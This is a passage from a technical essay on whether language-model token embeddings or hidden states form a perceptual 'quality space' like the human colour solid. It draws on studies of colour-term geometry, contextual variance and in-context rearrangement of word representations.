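|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 (average) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The middle three columns of numbers come from the samples of 122, and the last two from the split by basic terms. In three of the five models, no later layer matches CIELAB better than layer 0, where context hasn't yet had any effect. These three models have separate output tables, while both Gemma models use the embedding table for output too. Perhaps an embedding table resembles colour space more when it isn't also the output table, but five models are far too few to show this.

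Most descriptions in this experiment contain more than one token, and English descriptions in the first dataset average about two words. The researchers took the mean of the vectors for all the tokens in a description, so a layer 0 vector is usually the average of several table rows. "Yellow green" and "green yellow" therefore get the same vector. When the researchers used only the last token, which at layer 0 is a single row, Mistral's best score fell from 0.22 to 0.04, while Qwen's rose from 0.19 to 0.23.

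Averaging also makes the positive scores harder to interpret. If the rows for "dark", "bright", "red" and "blue" were random vectors of equal length in thousands of dimensions, they would be almost at right angles, so no two of these words would be similar. The averages for "dark red" and "bright red" would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 because they share "red", compared with about 0 for "dark red" and "bright blue". A table that contained no information about colour could therefore get a positive score just because colour names share words. Loyola and colleagues report that shuffled and random baselines score near zero, but those baselines don't seem to preserve the shared words. A better control would be to randomly swap the rows among tokens before averaging.

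Shared words probably also explain some of the gap between descriptions with and without basic colour terms. The 2,916 descriptions with a basic term draw on the same 11 words, whereas descriptions without one, such as "dull teal" and "shark skin", can have no words in common. The researchers' explanation, which could also be true, is that basic terms refer to standard categories that correspond to regions of colour space, while indirect names give a text-only model little information about the colour.

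Even the best scores are low. Text gives a model information about how people use colour words, which is only loosely related to how colours look. Names are also coarse, so two patches that people both call "dark green" get identical vectors even if they are many JNDs apart. CIELAB is also a poor guide to large perceived differences. Scores for the same colours described in two languages were much higher, averaging 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and falling to between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. The table seems to arrange colour words in a way that is fairly similar across languages but only weakly similar to human colour vision.

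Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read colour properties from each layer, and these did best a few layers above the embedding table. Accuracy in telling warm colours from cool ones peaked at 96.7% at layer 6 in Mistral, 95.0% at layer 4 in Llama and 90.8% at layer 2 in Qwen. They conclude that alignment with CIELAB predicts how useful a layer is, but in the English samples alignment peaked at layer 0 in all three models. They calculated 120 correlations between geometry and accuracy, and 15 were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance.

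### Words with several meanings and names with several tokens

"Orange" is both a fruit and a colour, but it has only one row in the embedding table. Gilpin (2025), in *The cell as a token*, explains that static embeddings put an ambiguous word somewhere between the positions its separate meanings would have. This distorts other distances as well. Suppose "red" and "lemon" belong 5 units apart, and "orange" belongs 1 unit from each. These distances can't all hold, because two points that are each 1 unit from "orange" can be at most 2 units apart. Either "orange" ends up too far from at least one of them, or "red" and "lemon" end up too close together.

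Karkada and colleagues ran into this problem with "May", which is also a common verb. They left it out when they plotted the circle of months from their altered Wikipedia data. In a large language model, when the prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer.

A defender of the table can say that the stimulus is the token, and the token "orange" is one stimulus. Its having two meanings is then no more of a problem than a grey patch being part of an elephant or a battleship. The averaging also loses less than it seems to. If the colour meaning contributes (3, 0) and the fruit meaning contributes (0, 4), the row is (3, 4), and a later layer can still recover either part. That could be why context restores the circle of months. But on this defence, the relevant distance is along the colour direction in some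 texts and along the fruit direction in others, and the table alone doesn't determine which.

Colour names that span several tokens have no row in the table. A phrase like "dark green" can be treated as two stimuli, much as a striped flag has no single place in the colour solid. This is less convincing for a word like "chartreuse", whose pieces may have nothing to do with colour. If the model treats "chartreuse" as the name of a colour, it can only do so in its hidden states, after attention has combined the pieces. So the table may be a quality space for tokens, but it can't be one for colour names in general.

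### The gaps between tokens

Colours shade into one another, but there may be no token between "red" and "orange", in which case a chain of JNDs can't connect them. Worse, every token normally has its own row, so the model could in principle respond differently to any two of them. If we count that as discrimination, every token is one step from every other, so "red" is as far from "orange" as from "Tuesday".

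One reply is that a few points can still lie on a continuous shape. The embeddings of the twelve months lie on a circle because the time of year is continuous and affects how people use many other words. Colour words could likewise be samples from a continuous space of hues.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reply in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They blended the rows for "apples" and "bananas" in different proportions and put the result into a prompt in place of a word. When they asked Llama 3 whether these things were red, its answer moved smoothly between yes and no as the proportions changed. It classed every blend as a fruit, and gave green as the most common colour for blends near the middle. Several other models gave similar results, even though no model had seen such vectors in training.

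This suggests a way to measure JNDs in a language model. An experimenter could start at the row for "red", move towards "orange", and record how far the vector moves before the model's output changes by some fixed amount. Repeating this would give a distance in steps, much like Rosenthal's. Because this distance counts only differences that affect the output, it would also avoid the problem that raw distances in a table can change without any change in behaviour.

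Some of this continuity is guaranteed, however. A transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors, so small enough changes to a row always produce small changes in the output. The green answer is more informative, but it may only mean that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. The blends are also not in the table, and no text could produce them. An experiment that used them would map the space of possible input vectors, of which the table contains a few tens of thousands. A defender could compare the blends to the pure spectral lights that vision scientists use, which hardly anyone sees outside a laboratory, but those lights still reach the eye in the usual way.

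### Is the table smooth, and do models share it?

Even with gaps, the rows might be samples from a smooth space with the same number of dimensions everywhere. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this on the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B by counting, for each token, how many other tokens lie within a given radius. In a smooth space with $k$ dimensions, the count grows in proportion to the radius to the power $k$, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 4 in a plane and by 8 in three-dimensional space. On logarithmic scales, the plot of count against radius is a straight line with slope $k$, so a sudden change in slope is evidence against smoothness.

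They found significant changes of slope at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma's 32,016, 40 of Mistral's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia's 50,254. This is about one token in a thousand, which is also about the rate of false alarms expected by chance at a significance threshold of 0.001, so the result depends on correcting for the number of tests. The reported p-values include this correction, and the smallest are below one in a million. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only start a word. Several others, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one grammatical role, which fits the idea that representing several uses with one row distorts the space around it.

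A token that passes the test might still be in an irregular region, since the researchers treat a pass as uninformative. A failure doesn't prove that the space has a sharp point, because a token in a smooth but tightly curved space could also fail. The estimated number of dimensions varies a lot even among ordinary tokens. At short range, half of Mistral's tokens have an estimate below 48, and a quarter are below 9.

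*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) responds to these findings by assuming smoothness only within small neighbourhoods of related tokens. That may be enough for a quality space, since Rosenthal's local relations need only a token's near neighbours, and even the colour solid isn't smooth at black and white, where it narrows to points. But a table whose number of dimensions varies from place to place is not much like the colour solid, which has three dimensions throughout.

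Different people's colour solids are similar enough for textbooks to print just one, so we might ask whether different models' embedding tables are also similar. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several models in the same family, calculated the cosine similarities between the tokens within each model, and correlated these similarities across models. Most correlations were high, even between models with different numbers of dimensions. Instruction tuning hardly changed the Llama 3 tables. But in the Llama 3 models with separate embedding and output tables, only the output tables matched well across models.

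Models trained in similar ways can apparently differ in the overall arrangement of their embedding tables, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that arrangement is what matters. The local arrangement is more consistent. Lee and colleagues expressed each token's vector as a weighted combination of its ten nearest neighbours, and for most tokens the weights were similar across models, even in the Llama 3 embedding tables. If Rosenthal is right that only local relations matter, "red" might have much the same place in all of these models. On Clark's view, which defines each quality by the whole structure, it probably wouldn't.

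Some tokens scored near zero on this comparison. Lee and colleagues suspect that these are tokens that almost never appear in the training data, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", so their rows may still be close to their random starting values. Such a token has a position in the space, but its distances to other tokens don't mean anything.

### Rows that the model hasn't looked up

Mental qualities belong to perceptual states, but a row of the token embedding table is only a list of stored weights. The row for "turquoise" is therefore not a state of seeing or reading "turquoise".

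A defender of the embedding table can answer that a quality space only has to map the qualities that could occur. When the model reads "turquoise", it copies that token's row into the layer-0 hidden state, and this copy occurs while the model processes a stimulus.

This answer deals with storage, but it locates the qualities at a stage before the model has processed the token. The closest counterpart in human vision is the response of the cone cells in the retina. Leaving adaptation aside, a cone absorbs the same amount of light from a grey patch whatever colour surrounds it, so cone responses are position-invariant. They also have a place for every light the eye can distinguish and provide the starting point for all later processing, so they meet most of the conditions that make the embedding table look promising. But the patch's apparent colour changes with its surround, and the colour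 solid is supposed to arrange apparent colours.

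## Hidden states as the quality space

The case for hidden states as a quality space depends first on how far context moves a token from its static embedding. If the model's layers added very little to that embedding, hidden states would be nearly the same as static embeddings, but if they added so much that the embedding had little influence, "red" would have no stable position in the space.

### Measuring how far context moves a word

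Ethayarajh defined two measures of this. Self-similarity takes a word's vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $n$ different sentences, all at the same layer, and averages the cosine similarity over every pair:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \ne j} \cos(x_j, x_k)$$

If context had no effect at that layer, all the vectors would be the same and self-similarity would be 1. If "red" has the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) in three sentences, the cosines for the three pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and their average, the self-similarity, is about 0.79.

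Maximum explainable variance, or MEV, is meant to show how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's vectors. It is the largest share of their total squared length that lies along any single direction. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, from largest to smallest, then

$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The three vectors for "red" each have length 1, so their total squared length is 3. The best single direction captures 2.58 of this, which gives an MEV of about 0.86.

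Hidden states occupy a narrow cone, so unrelated words can also have similar vectors, and a self-similarity of 0.79 is not as high as it sounds. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline, the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer. With a baseline of 0.6, roughly the average for GPT-2 in layers 2 to 8, the adjusted self-similarity is only 0.19, so the vectors for "red" are just a little more alike than those of unrelated words. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of almost any two words point in nearly the same direction.

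Ethayarajh tested three older models from 2018 and 2019: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo isn't a transformer, and both it and BERT use the text on both sides of a word. In all three models, adjusted self-similarity was lower in the upper layers, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh inferred that a word's vectors vary more because of the variety of texts it appears in than because of the number of its meanings, and that the models do not represent each word with a small set of sense vectors.

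### What "less than 5%" measures

Later papers often repeat Ethayarajh's finding that a static embedding can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, gives the figure for BERT without mentioning a baseline. Ethayarajh calculated the figure by subtracting the maximum explainable variance (MEV) of randomly chosen words from the average MEV, because a single direction explains much of the variance in any set of vectors that lie in a narrow cone. The subtraction makes a big difference for GPT-2, whose raw MEV averaged about 30% in layers 2 to 11, only slightly higher than the MEV of random words. For ELMo and BERT, the raw figure was already under 5%.

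These numbers seem inconsistent with the formula. For vectors of equal length, MEV can never be lower than self-similarity (in the example, MEV is 0.86 and self-similarity is 0.79). Random words in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8 have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike, so the raw MEV should be at least about 60%. The most likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted the average vector first, as variance calculations normally do. In that case, MEV describes the shape of a word's cloud of vectors, not its size. If all the vectors for "red" lay very close to one point, with tiny deviations spread evenly over 50 directions, a fixed vector would replace them almost perfectly, but no single direction would account for more than 2% of the variance.

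In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measure the size of a word's cloud using the identity that the average squared length of its vectors equals the squared length of their average plus their variance. The three vectors for "red" have an average squared length of 1, and their average, (0.8, 0.47), has a squared length of 0.86, so their variance is 0.14. Using that average as a fixed vector for "red" would therefore miss only 14% of the average squared length. In real transformers, they found that the variance within each token's cloud grows with depth relative to the variance between tokens. This agrees with Ethayarajh that context matters more in higher layers, but it doesn't imply that a word's occurrences have almost nothing in common.

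Ethayarajh's other results also suggest that the vectors for a word's different occurrences have much in common. One experiment used the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors as a static embedding for that word. The embeddings made this way from BERT's first layer beat two standard static embeddings, GloVe and FastText, on most benchmarks.

### Later measurements

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking Ethayarajh's question again. They took words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and divided the variation among hidden states into four parts. In six small models, the word itself accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, and whether it was a noun or a verb accounted for 1% to 3%. The combination of the two, such as "walk" as a verb, accounted for another 2% to 8%, and the specific text for the remaining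 56% to 72%. These percentages aren't comparable with Ethayarajh's 5%, because they include differences between words as well as between occurrences of one word. They may be more useful for a quality space, since they indicate how much of a hidden state's position depends on which word it belongs to.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports a similar figure, but for hidden states grouped by the token that came next. In 14 models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in a late layer, or 69% in the largest GPT-2. The states just before "wine" therefore differ a lot from one another, but the result does not show how far context moves "wine" itself.

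The hidden states of newer models still lie in a narrow cone. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that, in the Llama models it examined, the similarity between words was mostly stable through the middle layers and rose again towards the last ones.

When an ambiguous word is used in two different senses, its two hidden states can move apart up to the middle layers and then closer together again. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of sentences that used different senses. In Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, the median cosine distance between a word's two hidden states was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. GPT-2 and a Llama model showed the same rise and fall. However, the next-token predictions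 for the two sentences kept diverging and differed most at the end.

These are raw cosine distances, so some of the late fall could come from the cone getting narrower. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that the cone is narrowest in the middle layers, which would make the peak there even more impressive. However, the Llama results above suggest the opposite for the last layers.

Some of the sentences also put the useful context after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a left-to-right model has read only "The" before it reaches "bank", so "river" can't affect the hidden state for "bank". Other pairs do put the context first, such as "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud". As a control for word order, the researchers compared the same word in rearranged sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the Llama model, the control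 distances were about a quarter to two fifths as large as those for ambiguous words, so most of the movement isn't due to word order, but a fair amount could be.

### Colour words with and without context

Unlike these experiments, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) is about colour. It compares hidden states for colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are all old models that read the text on both sides of a word. To get those positions, Abdou and colleagues took the names that 51 people gave to each of 330 Munsell chips and averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips that shared a name. They kept the 18 most common names.

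They fed each colour word to the models in three ways. The word appeared alone, with only the markers that open and close a text, in sentences sampled at random from the web, or in controlled sentences that were identical except for the colour word, such as "the skirt is red", "i have a red skirt" and "the red skirt is there". Three such frames and 18 objects gave 54 sentences for each word. When there was more than one sentence, the researchers averaged the word's hidden states over all of them.

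The score, Kendall's τ, reflects how often the model and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more similar. A τ of 0.24 means they agree about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

| Condition | BERT, best layer | BERT, average of layers | ELECTRA, best layer | ELECTRA, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
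| Controlled sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Colour words presented alone scored badly, averaging almost exactly zero across layers, although RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33. Abdou and colleagues point out that colour words had probably never appeared in isolation in the models' training data. Presenting a word alone seems to create an unusual context of its own, more like a single light in a dark room than a patch on a neutral background. Placing the words in sentences raised the scores a lot, and random sentences did slightly better than controlled ones.

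However, FastText scored 0.23 with one static vector per word, so context only made hidden states about as good as an ordinary static embedding. That fits Loyola and colleagues' later results, in which layer 0 often matched CIELAB best. Averaging over sentences also gives each word a single static vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colour words in any one sentence have a colour-like arrangement.

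The researchers also trained a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Controlled sentences gave the best scores, 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, compared with 0.75 for both models when the word appeared alone. These differences are small, and the test is weak evidence of how the words are arranged, because each chip's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it. With only 18 words and over a thousand dimensions, a linear map can send each word to its own typical colour almost regardless of the arrangement. FastText scored 0.72, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored at least 0.70.

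Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched CIELAB less well, while those that more often modify nouns matched it better. So the texts a word appears in affect its position. Williams suggests that a model might exploit a correspondence between its internal states and the way people use colour words. Since that usage has a structure like that of the colours, the match with the colours could be a side effect of matching usage.

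### The case for hidden states

The main reason to prefer hidden states is that the colour solid arranges apparent colours, which already reflect their surroundings. If a token's quality resembles the perceived colour of a patch, it should also reflect its context. Rosenthal replies that a quality space only has to contain the repertoire of qualities and needn't predict which one will occur. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't favour the embedding table over hidden states, because the set of hidden states a model can produce is also a repertoire.

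Hidden states are also what the model computes with. Every layer after the first takes them as input, and the embedding table affects the output only through them. Suppose a model continues "He fished from the bank" with something about water, and "She robbed the bank" with something about police. The model has distinguished the two senses of "bank", so by Clark's argument about sensory states, some internal state must differ between them. The embedding row for "bank" is the same in both sentences.

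One text contains "fished" and the other "robbed", so the texts use different rows of the embedding table for their other words, and those rows contain all the information the model needs. A defender of the table could therefore say that the difference lies there. But on that view the model distinguishes only whole texts, never one "bank" from another, and a quality space for whole texts would be much larger than the table and very different from it.

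### Is context like a coloured surround?

Simultaneous contrast shifts a patch's apparent colour along the dimensions of colour space. A grey square on a red page looks greenish grey, a colour that some other patch has on a neutral background. Moving "bank" from a text about fishing to one about robbery changes what the word refers to, which is more like seeing an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. The lines look much the same either way, and it isn't obvious that the viewer's sensory qualities change at all.

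A colour word might give a closer parallel. "Red" refers to a colour in both "Her hair is red" and "The wine is red", though not to the same one. But context works in the opposite direction from simultaneous contrast. A red surround makes a patch look less red, whereas the word "wine" shifts "red" towards the colour of wine. This is more like the way a grey picture of a banana looks slightly yellow. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the hidden state for "red" is closer to the one for "purple" after "The wine is" than after "Her hair is". Abdou and colleagues averaged over objects, so their data can't be used to test this.

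In colour experiments, matching shows where context has moved a patch in the quality space. The grey square on the red page matches a greenish square on grey, and looks different from the same grey square on a yellow page. If context moved words in the same way, "bank" in a text about rivers should match "shore" better than it matches "bank" in a text about money. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested 407 ambiguous words in nine models with up to 70 billion weights and found the opposite. They compared activity inside the feed-forward networks, which is closely related to the hidden states but not identical. In every model, the same word with two different meanings produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the different words.

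The advantage of the word over its meaning shrank with depth, at least in GPT-2, but stayed above zero at every layer in all the models. Some of this remaining advantage is unsurprising, because every hidden state still includes the token's original row of the embedding table. Perceived colour seems to keep much less of the original stimulus. A viewer doesn't usually notice that the greenish square and the bluish square reflect the same light.

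Hidden states also carry a lot besides meaning. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses a statistical method to split hidden states into components, then labels each component based on the texts that activate it. In one example paragraph, the word "bank" occurs four times, twice for a financial bank and twice for a riverbank. At the embedding layer of GPT-2, all four necessarily have identical components. In later layers, the first has components for finance, but also for coming early in the document and for following "the". The second, after "sitting on the grassy", has components for water, crouching and body movement. The fourth refers to a bank of earth, but it has financial components because the model hasn't yet processed "of earth" and the preceding words mention accounts and vaults.

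Syntax shows up clearly in Houghton and colleagues' data too. Even after they removed from the hidden states everything that a word's uses have in common and everything that nouns or verbs have in common, a simple classifier could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

In the upper layers, hidden states also reflect what the model is about to output. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers altered a model's internal states while it worked on a problem that began with the name of a month. Altering the state for the month mattered mostly in the early layers, while altering the last token's state mattered mostly in the last third, when the model was settling on its answer. Hidden states differ in this respect from colour appearances, which don't normally include a prediction of the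 next colour.

A defender of hidden states can reply that human visual states aren't purely about colour either. Someone who sees a red square on the left also sees its shape and location, which a theorist who wants a colour space simply ignores. A researcher could do the same with a language model by keeping only the directions that encode colour. Abdou and colleagues found that 30 to 40 dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variance in CIELAB coordinates, nearly as much as all the dimensions together (though the same worry about 18 words applies here). But the researcher chose colour as the quality to look for. An experimenter can find the dimensions of human colour vision by asking people to tell patches apart, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a token's position in the text, part of speech or likely next word belongs to its quality or is just other information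 in the state. Goodman's question "similar in what respect?" therefore still has to be answered.

Contrast effects are also much more predictable than the effects of context in a language model. For uniform surrounds, Vattuone and colleagues could describe contrast with one formula and two parameters per person. The nearest equivalent for language models comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They recorded how much each common token attends, on average, to each other token and what each token typically contributes, then used these averages to predict what an attention head would do in a particular text. The predictions tended to be furthest off when a prompt required the model to repeat an earlier pattern or learn from examples. So the effect of context on a token depends partly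 on the average relations between pairs of tokens and partly on the specific text.

### One space, with context choosing the point

A proposal intermediate between the embedding table and the hidden states is that the model has one fixed space of possible states, and context determines which point a token occupies. Williams describes a layer of a network in these terms. Each unit is an axis, and the layer's activity at any moment is a point. Changing the text moves the point but leaves the axes the same.

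Suppose a layer had just two units. "Red" might be at (4, 1) after "Her hair is" and at (2, 3) after "The wine is", while "purple" is at (2.1, 3) after "The paint is". On this proposal, the red of the wine has nearly the same quality as the purple of the paint, and a quite different quality from the red of the hair. Position invariance fails because "red" has no single place, but the repertoire is the same in every context. Colour appearance models treat colour the same way.

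A good argument for this proposal is that the next layer applies the same weights to every vector it receives, whatever text produced it. If two tokens have exactly the same hidden state at the same position, and the states of all the other tokens are the same too, the rest of the computation will be identical. A point in the space therefore has a constant role in the model, unlike a word. Comparing hidden states also lets us say when two tokens in different texts have the same quality, without relying on the model's own reports.

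Scott and colleagues replaced a hidden state in one text with the corresponding state from another, then let the model finish its computation. For pairs of unrelated meanings, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens after a late-layer replacement matched those predicted for the text that supplied the state. In the last layer a match is guaranteed, since the model calculates its prediction from that state alone. The middle layers are more informative, because the moved state still has to interact with the other tokens in its new text. The overlap there was between 66% and 79%, compared with 23% to 34% in the early layers, so a state seems to keep much, but not all, of its effect in a new context. Some pairs can't have contributed to this result, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", since a left-to-right model has the same state for "bank"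 in both.

The proposal can also explain why a word seems to have a usual place. Adler and colleagues describe each token as a cloud of occurrences around a centre, and each hidden state as an average component plus a part that the context supplies. They predicted the centres using only the embedding table, the model's weights and its average attention between common tokens. In GPT-2, the predicted centres had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the real ones through the middle layers, after subtracting the overall average. The predictions were also good for most layers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, but not for the Llama models. Running each token through the model without any surrounding text gave a worse prediction of its centre at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. A token's usual place thus already reflects the contexts it usually appears in. The colour solid also depends on a context,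 the grey background that vision scientists agreed on as a standard, but nobody has chosen a standard text for language models.

One objection is that the proposal is too easy to satisfy. Any layer with 4,096 units has the same 4,096-dimensional space of possible states in every context, simply because it always has the same units. This is as trivial as the invariance of a lookup table. To be substantive, the proposal has to concern the points that tokens actually reach. If "red" can reach a place in one text that "purple" reaches in another, then context moves tokens around a shared space, much as a surround moves patches around the colour solid. If "red" always stays in its own neighbourhood, it can match hardly anything else, and each token has a small space of its own.

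The evidence is mixed on whether each word's hidden states keep to their own neighbourhood. Ait Hou and Hwa's results suggest that they mostly do, since even a close synonym is further away than the same word with another meaning. Ethayarajh's results suggest that the neighbourhoods largely disappear in the last layer of GPT-2, where two occurrences of a word were hardly more alike than two random words. But the last layer is also where the states have most to do with predicting the next token. Exact matches are very unlikely in thousands of dimensions, so a fair test would have to use a kind of just-noticeable difference (JND), counting two states as the same when swapping them makes no noticeable difference to the output.

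A theorist who accepts the proposal also has to choose a layer, since each layer has its own set of reachable points. The middle layers look like the best choice, because by then the model has used the context but hasn't yet turned fully to prediction. The choice may matter a good deal, since Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that a longer context changes the arrangement of the states most in the middle layers of Gemma 2.

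## When context changes the distances themselves

A context that shifted every token by the same vector would leave the distances between tokens unchanged. If it shifted "red" and "orange" by different vectors, the distance between them would usually change. Both cases are compatible with the proposal that context only picks a point in one fixed space.

When the prompt changes, words' hidden states seem to move partly together and partly in their own directions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how far, and in which direction, the hidden states of about a thousand words move when a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept:") is replaced by each of five others, one of which mentions the word's "sensory and perceptual properties". Across 23 models, the reported spread implies that a word's movement typically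 pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction. A uniform shift would give 0 degrees, and unrelated movements would give about 90. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than others, though the correlation was modest (about −0.2 to −0.3). So prompts like these change distances, but perhaps not by enough to change which words are most alike.

### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, set out to rearrange a model's representations of words through context. They placed 16 familiar words with little in common, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated texts by random walks on the grid, listing the words visited. Each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, a word directly above, below or beside the current one. They gave these texts to Llama-3.1-8B, a model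 with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The texts never describe the grid, so the model can infer it only from which words follow which.

Averaging a word's hidden states over its recent occurrences gives one point per word at each layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, then reduces the 16 averages to two dimensions so they can be drawn. After a short walk the drawing doesn't resemble the grid, but after a long one the averages at layer 26 form a recognisable, slightly irregular grid.

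Another version put the words on a ring and used a list of randomly chosen neighbouring pairs as the text. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring. At layer 6 their states were close together, as expected for two fruits, but around layer 26 they were almost directly opposite each other. This opposition was clearer with longer texts.

This is a bigger change than the surround experiments found in people. Under the law that Vattuone and colleagues fitted to their data, a surround can stretch the gaps between colours but can't reverse their order along an axis. For example, a red surround can push red and orange apart without making them opposites.

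### Measuring the rearrangement

Drawings can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the rearrangement with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It is the sum of the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid or ring and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. The formula counts each pair of neighbours twice, so some researchers halve it.

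Suppose three words form a chain, with "apple" next to "bird" and "bird" next to "car", and their states start at 0, 3 and 1 on a line. The squared distances between neighbours are 9 and 4, so the energy is 13, counting each pair once. If the text moves the states to 0, 1 and 2, both squared distances become 1 and the energy falls to 2.

The energy would be 0 if all three words had the same state, so a low energy doesn't prove that the model has learned the chain. One remedy is to divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs, including those that aren't neighbours. In the example, this ratio falls from 13/14 (0.93) to 2/6 (0.33) after the rearrangement. Park and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with standardised states, which rules out this trivial solution, and got similar but noisier results.

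In Llama, the energy fell as the text got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure before using it to predict.

### A week in the wrong order

Unlike apples and birds, weekdays have a usual order, and language models tend to arrange them in a ring. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a new ring in a scrambled order and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the old ring still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. But the model's predictions changed from following the normal week to following the scrambled one as it saw more examples.

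Adding a new ring changes the distances between days even if the old ring stays intact. Suppose the old ring has a radius of 2 and the new one, at right angles to it, has a radius of 1 and runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. On the old ring alone, Monday is 1.7 units from Tuesday and 3.1 from Wednesday. With both rings, Monday is 2.6 units from Tuesday and 3.2 from Wednesday. Tuesday is still closer, but the gap has shrunk from 1.4 units to 0.6. A comparison that used only the first two components would miss the change that appears when all four are used, because distances within the old ring stay the same.

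A stated rule can have a stronger effect than examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the normal calendar didn't apply, listed a scrambled week, and asked questions such as what comes two steps after Monday. They compared distances between the models' hidden states for the seven days with distances on the scrambled ring and on the normal one. In a 31-billion-weight Gemma model, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the scrambled ring and −0.03 with the normal one. When they described the days as a family tree instead, the states grouped by level in the tree and the ring disappeared. Small models did much worse, and for an 8-billion-weight Llama the correlation with the scrambled ring was 0.08.

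David and Fomin took these states from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. At the day's own token, earlier in the question, the states were still in the normal order, even though the model had already read the new rule. Where the states were read may explain part of the disagreement with Park and colleagues, along with the difference between rules and examples. It also matters for identifying a token's quality, because the rearranged state belonged to a whole question about Monday, while the state at "Monday" itself kept its usual neighbours.

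They also swapped the hidden state of the day in the question for that of another day. In every test on the Gemma model, the answer became the day that followed the substituted one in the order the prompt specified. So the state at the day's token may work like a name, with the rest of the prompt supplying the order. This isn't certain, because each substituted state came from a run with the same rule and may already have encoded some of the new order.

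The models were also poor at moving around the scrambled ring. They could always give the next day, but without written reasoning, their accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, while it stayed close to 100% in the normal week. The Gemma model averaged 57% on the scrambled ring over one to six steps. When told to reason one step at a time, the model got every scrambled question right.

### Is the new arrangement a by-product?

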